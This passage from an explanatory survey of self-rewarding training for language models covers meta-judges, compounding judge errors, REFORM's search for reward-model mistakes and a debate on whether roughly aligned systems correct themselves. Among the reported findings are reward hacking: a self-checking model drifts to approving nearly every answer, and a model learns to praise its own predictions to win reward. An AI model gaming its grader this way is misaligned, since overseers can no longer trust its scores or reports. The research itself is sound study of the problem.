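To keep answers from growing longer, the method paired the shortest answer scoring near the top, as the winner, with the longest answer scoring near the bottom, as the loser. For example, if the best answer scored 5 and the worst 3, any answer above 4.2 counted as near the top in the final round. Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters.

The table gives length-adjusted win rates (%) against GPT-4 Turbo. The self-rewarding version used the same length control but had no meta-judge.

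| Round | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

Self-rewarding had nearly levelled off by the fourth round. On a harder set of questions, its score fell from 28.2 to 27.3 per cent in that round, while meta-rewarding reached 29.1. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the meta-judge's benefit on these questions is uncertain.

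The meta-judge quickly became more biased. It initially preferred the judgement that gave the higher score 63 per cent of the time, but this rose to 98 per cent after one round of training. When two judgements gave the same score, it went from almost no preference for the one it read first to choosing it 88 per cent of the time. The judge learned from these choices, and over two rounds its average mark for answers from the unchanged starting model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. That left little room to distinguish good answers from very good ones, a distinction that *EvoRS* (2026) identifies as essential for a useful reward.

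The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and they say that the bias towards the first judgement prevented further improvement in the third. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain didn't last. A meta-judge with the same parameters as the judge adds no information about what people want, so it can only make the judge more consistent with its existing tendencies.

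### Stretching a small set of human labels

In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) used a loop that trained only the reward model, not the policy. They trained it on 15 per cent of a collection of human comparisons, had it label the rest, and retrained it on its highest-confidence labels. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points, to within 0.3 points of a reward model trained on all the human labels.

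The first pass helped most. The second helped least, and in one case lowered accuracy, because the model was learning from pairs it could already order. The third pass therefore used pairs of similar quality.

Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that accuracy will not fall if the first reward model does better than chance and its confident labels are right more than half the time. These conditions are too weak to rule out a consistent error. If a reward model confidently prefers the longer answer, and the longer answer is usually better, most of its labels are right, but retraining on them strengthens the preference for length. The answers in this experiment also came from fixed collections, and the researchers trained a policy only once, at the end. The results show that developers can get much more use out of human labels on existing data, but provide little evidence about a policy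 that changes every round.

### What a closed loop converges to

There is a theorem that seems to favour self-grading. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, proved that the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. In their analysis, an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model would write it. The formula for training with a KL penalty, with each round's policy kept close to the last, then becomes

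$$P_{k+1}(y \mid x) \propto P_k(y \mid x)\, e^{\log P_k(y \mid x)/\beta} = P_k(y \mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

If $\beta = 1$ and a prompt has two possible answers, each round squares the odds between them. If the starting model gives one answer a probability of 60 per cent, that probability rises to 69 per cent after one round, 84 after two and 96 after three, whether or not it is the better answer.

A "poor" model in this theorem is one whose most likely answer has a low probability. The theorem shows that repeated rounds make this probability high. This can help in mathematics, where the answer a model gives most often is frequently correct. It would be less useful to an editor, since a model's most probable story is likely to be its most predictable one.

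### Easier marks instead of better answers

A self-grading model can raise its reward by writing better or by marking more generously. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) studies a model that checks its own answers against a list of requirements, and points out that both changes happen in the same parameters. Nothing in ordinary training favours better writing over more generous marking. Without safeguards, the checker drifted towards approving almost every answer on almost every requirement. The model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test that a program can check independently, fell by about 19 points in 400 steps, to well below where it had started.

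The answers can also influence the judge directly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model that predicts how software environments will respond, learned during training to earn reward by praising its own predictions. As part of the fix, the developers based some of the reward on a rule-based check that praise couldn't affect.

Such training can also fail for reasons other than self-grading. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a model's success rate on programming problems rose from 25 to 81 per cent in 50 steps, then fell close to zero by step 200. The paper attributes this to over-optimization, which narrowed the policy and overwrote more general skills. Proving that a changing judge caused a collapse therefore requires a comparison with a judge that stays the same.

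### A judge that changes and one that doesn't

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions about safety and treated GPT-5's verdicts as correct. They reversed some of the model's own labels to control how often its judgements agreed with GPT-5's at the start. Before training, 89.9 per cent of the model's answers were good by GPT-5's standard.

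| Agreement with GPT-5 at the start | Change in good answers after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (no labels reversed) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 points |
| 72.1% | −13.3 points |
| 17.0% | −78.3 points |

In the 72.1 per cent case, the model lost only about half a point in the first round. After that, the model that kept judging with its updated parameters lost another 12.8 points, while one trained on labels from a frozen judge lost 0.1. Nearly all the damage came from the judge getting worse along with the policy. A few bad labels make the policy slightly worse, and because the same update makes the judge less accurate, the next round's labels are worse too.

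The point at which a model collapses differs between models. When Llama 3.2 3B judged its own answers, it agreed with GPT-5 on 71.8 per cent of them, and its share of good answers fell from 88.6 per cent to 45.4 per cent in three rounds without any reversed labels. Its answers had started out almost as good as the larger model's, so a developer who looked only at answer quality would not have expected such different results. Checking its judgements against an outside standard would have given some warning.

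Zhu and colleagues also tested a way to slow the judge's drift from its starting verdicts. At the start of each round, they worked out which parameter changes would alter the model's verdicts on 16 sample answers, then halved the part of each update in those directions. With this method, the smaller model finished at 84.4 per cent instead of 45.4, and three stronger models lost no more than 0.3 points compared with training without it. But the method slows changes to wrong verdicts as well as right ones, so it does not correct the faults the judge started with.

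### Whether models favour their own writing

A judge's faults do the most damage when the policy shares them. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found that all of them favoured their own outputs, although GPT-4o did so only slightly. The bias seemed to extend to related models. In nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models, the judge favoured the other model's output.

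Such results are hard to interpret because a model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) runs sanity checks on the usual measurements for this kind of problem. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that judges shared a preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for text from their own model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that telling a judge that a text is its own or another's can also bias it in both directions.

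If each model mainly favours its own writing, a developer can solve much of the problem by using a judge from another company. But if models share a taste, the new judge will like the same faults as the first, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation when it isn't. The Meta team's judges preferred model-written sections whichever model had written them, which suggests that shared taste is the bigger worry for good writing.

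### Rewriting the grader during training

Some systems use another model to monitor and correct the grader while the policy trains. *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta Policy Optimization, in which a meta-reward model repeatedly refines the reward model's prompt during training, both to close loopholes and to save people the work of writing detailed grading instructions. Ye and Benton's loop also rewrites a grader's instructions between rounds, but it uses an expert's critiques to identify what is missing.

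*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a later system called Dynalize, tested on counselling and creative writing. A separate language model periodically reads the policy's outputs and their scores, looks for bad behaviour that the reward model seems to reward, and writes penalties for it. The reward model remains the main measure of quality. Because the language model sees many outputs at once, it can catch habits that a grader seeing one answer at a time would miss, such as ending every story with a sunrise.

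In both systems, though, a language model determines what counts as a loophole. The systems can penalise habits that the model identifies as bad, but not a fault that all models rate highly. A developer could measure how many faults the model misses by asking editors to list the recurring faults in the same 50 stories and comparing their lists with the model's.

### Searching for answers the reward model gets wrong

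Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) present REFORM in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*. The method uses a reward model to help find its own mistakes, by searching for good answers that the model scores low and bad answers that it scores high.

To find a good answer with a low score, REFORM starts with a policy trained on human preferences. As this policy writes, the system considers its most probable next words $w$ and picks the one that minimizes

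$$r(x, y_{\text{so far}} + w) - \alpha \log P(w \mid x, y_{\text{so far}}).$$

The first term steers towards a low reward and the second keeps the text fluent. The paper prints a plus sign between the terms, which would favour improbable words. To get bad answers with high scores, REFORM steers a second policy towards a high reward. This policy is trained on the same comparisons with the labels swapped, so that it prefers the answers people rejected.

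Suppose people preferred a refusal to a harmful answer. The search might produce a blunt refusal that the reward model scores below the harmful answer. REFORM adds this pair to the training data, with the refusal marked as better, and trains a new reward model on the old and new pairs.

REFORM treats a low score as a mistake because the policy that wrote the answer had learned from human labels, so the answer is presumably good. The score alone can't show that it is wrong. The outside signal therefore comes from the original human comparisons, passed on through the two policies, and no person looks at the new answers.

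This presumption is weakest when the search forces a policy to keep choosing low-scoring words, because the policy may end up writing a bad answer, and REFORM would then teach the reward model to score it highly. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check whether the answers still belonged to the right class, and suggest that a project with more money could have people label them. An error in the original human labels would also go undetected, because the policies and the reward model all learned from those labels.

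REFORM searched for variants of 5 per cent of the training pairs and enlarged the training set by about a tenth. On average, the new reward models lost less accuracy than the originals when the researchers padded answers, repeated phrases or misspelled harmful words, but they did slightly worse when harmful words were in capitals. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 per cent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 on the other. With 512 test pairs in each dataset, both drops could be chance. The experiment covered one round of repair, and nobody yet knows whether a second search would find fewer mistakes or just different ones.

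### How errors build up over rounds

The formula used earlier for errors passed between levels of helpers also works for rounds of a loop. Let $e_k$ be the share of the policy's answers that the judge scores wrongly in round $k$. Then

$$e_{k+1} = a\,e_k + b,$$

where $a$ is the share of the errors that survives correction and $b$ is the new error that each round adds. If $a$ is greater than 1, old errors produce more errors than the loop removes.

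The table uses invented numbers, in per cent, with $e_0 = 10$ and $b = 2$. The fourth column adds a different kind of error, which neither the model nor the raters can detect. It starts at 3 per cent and grows by a tenth each round, because training makes overrated answers more common and nobody marks them down.

| Round | Visible error, $a = 0.5$ | Visible error, $a = 1.1$ | Unseen error | Total, with $a = 0.5$ |
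|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 13.0 | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 19.9 | 4.0 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 28.3 | 4.8 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 57.8 | 7.8 | 11.8 |

With $a = 0.5$, visible error settles at $b/(1-a) = 4$ per cent, whatever its starting point. With $a = 1.1$, it passes 50 per cent before round ten, which makes the judge less accurate than random guessing. Small differences in $a$ matter more than the quality of the first judge. The real process is unlikely to stay linear for that long, but errors do shrink in some cases and grow in others. If we ignore $b$, Zhu and colleagues' results for unaltered training imply that $a$ was about 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, whose disagreement with GPT-5 fell from 15.2 to 8.9 per cent over three rounds. For the 3-billion-parameter model, disagreement rose from 28.2 to 55.6 per cent, so $a$ was about 1.25.

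The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) likewise identifies the checking step as the bottleneck in self-training. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that biases from selection and self-labelling tend to grow over rounds. According to the review, performance on rare cases also gets worse early, so an average score may hide the first signs of decline.

The last column of the table is the most worrying. Total error is lowest around round three and then climbs, but the measurable error keeps falling, so a developer would see ten rounds of steady progress. Casper and colleagues make a related point about ordinary RLHF, where human approval both trains the reward model and evaluates the resulting policy, so the reward model and the evaluation are likely to fail in the same places. More rounds with the same raters don't help with this kind of error, but a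 new way of observing the behaviour might, such as a second camera on the robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object.

### Whether a roughly aligned system corrects itself

Paul Christiano, lead author on the 2017 experiments with short clips, makes an optimistic argument about such loops. He imagines an agent that is trying to do what its overseers want but has a slightly distorted idea of what that is. Because it is trying to help, it would want its successors to have the overseers' real preferences, so it would help people find and repair its faults, whereas an agent that simply pursued its own goals would pass the distortion on. Each repair makes the agent better at helping with the next one. Christiano describes the target as having a broad basin of attraction, like a bowl in which a ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside the rim.

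In the formula, $a$ is below 1 for any system that starts close enough to the target. Zhu and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern, since the same model improved when it started at 84.8 per cent agreement and got worse when it started at 72.1. But it supports Christiano only weakly, because the runs lasted three rounds, GPT-5 defined the target, and the model wasn't helping anyone to look for its faults.

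Critics reply that iteration removes only the faults that people can detect. A fault that raters mistake for a merit earns more reward every round, so $a$ is above 1 for that fault, however good the rest of the system is. Even if there is a basin, the system would settle on whatever looks best to the raters.

Christiano's side can answer that the assistant helps people detect problems they would otherwise miss. An honest assistant would tell the raters that the robot hand isn't touching the object. The experiments with trained critics only partly support this, since raters found more hidden flaws with help but still missed more than half.

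Christiano's argument is plausible if the system can identify its fault as a fault and training has rewarded it for reporting problems. The argument fails if the fault lies in the system's concept of the target. For example, a model whose concept of good writing includes ornate prose won't report that prose as a problem, however helpful the model is, so someone with a different idea of good writing has to object.

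### Who decides what people value

Sophie Bridgers, one of the researchers who tested the AI fact-checker described earlier, and the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner debated whether that someone has to be human.

Bridgers and colleagues hold that people are by definition the source of information about human values. They accept that a random group of people may describe those values badly or apply them badly under time pressure. But an action that nobody would endorse, even under the best conditions for thinking about it, isn't in line with human values. Values also change, so people will have to keep giving some input.

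Steiner agrees that the information has to come from people, but denies that their answers reveal it directly. People answer differently in different contexts, and may reject their own verdict when asked about it more abstractly. An AI system could learn to predict all of this. Steiner argues that if it can accurately predict what a committee would say about a proposal, the committee doesn't need to meet. A real meeting might even be worse than the prediction, because an AI system can manipulate the people in the room. Steiner would rather have AI learn an idea of human values that allows for people's inconsistency than try to make people more consistent.

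Bridgers and colleagues ask how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. Finding out requires human input, though it could be careful deliberation instead of quick ratings. They concede that people could do less once a system had proved accurate, but they would still want continued checks, since values may shift and a system could behave differently after release than in testing.

A model that predicts a committee's verdict is a reward model, and reward models have repeatedly become less accurate once a policy trained against them. Good predictions on past proposals are therefore poor evidence about proposals written to win the predicted vote. For now, that is a strong practical reason to keep convening the committee. But the committee can also be wrong. Raters have defended choices they never made and changed their criteria halfway through a session, so when a good predictor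 and a tired editor disagree, the editor should look again before anyone retrains the model.
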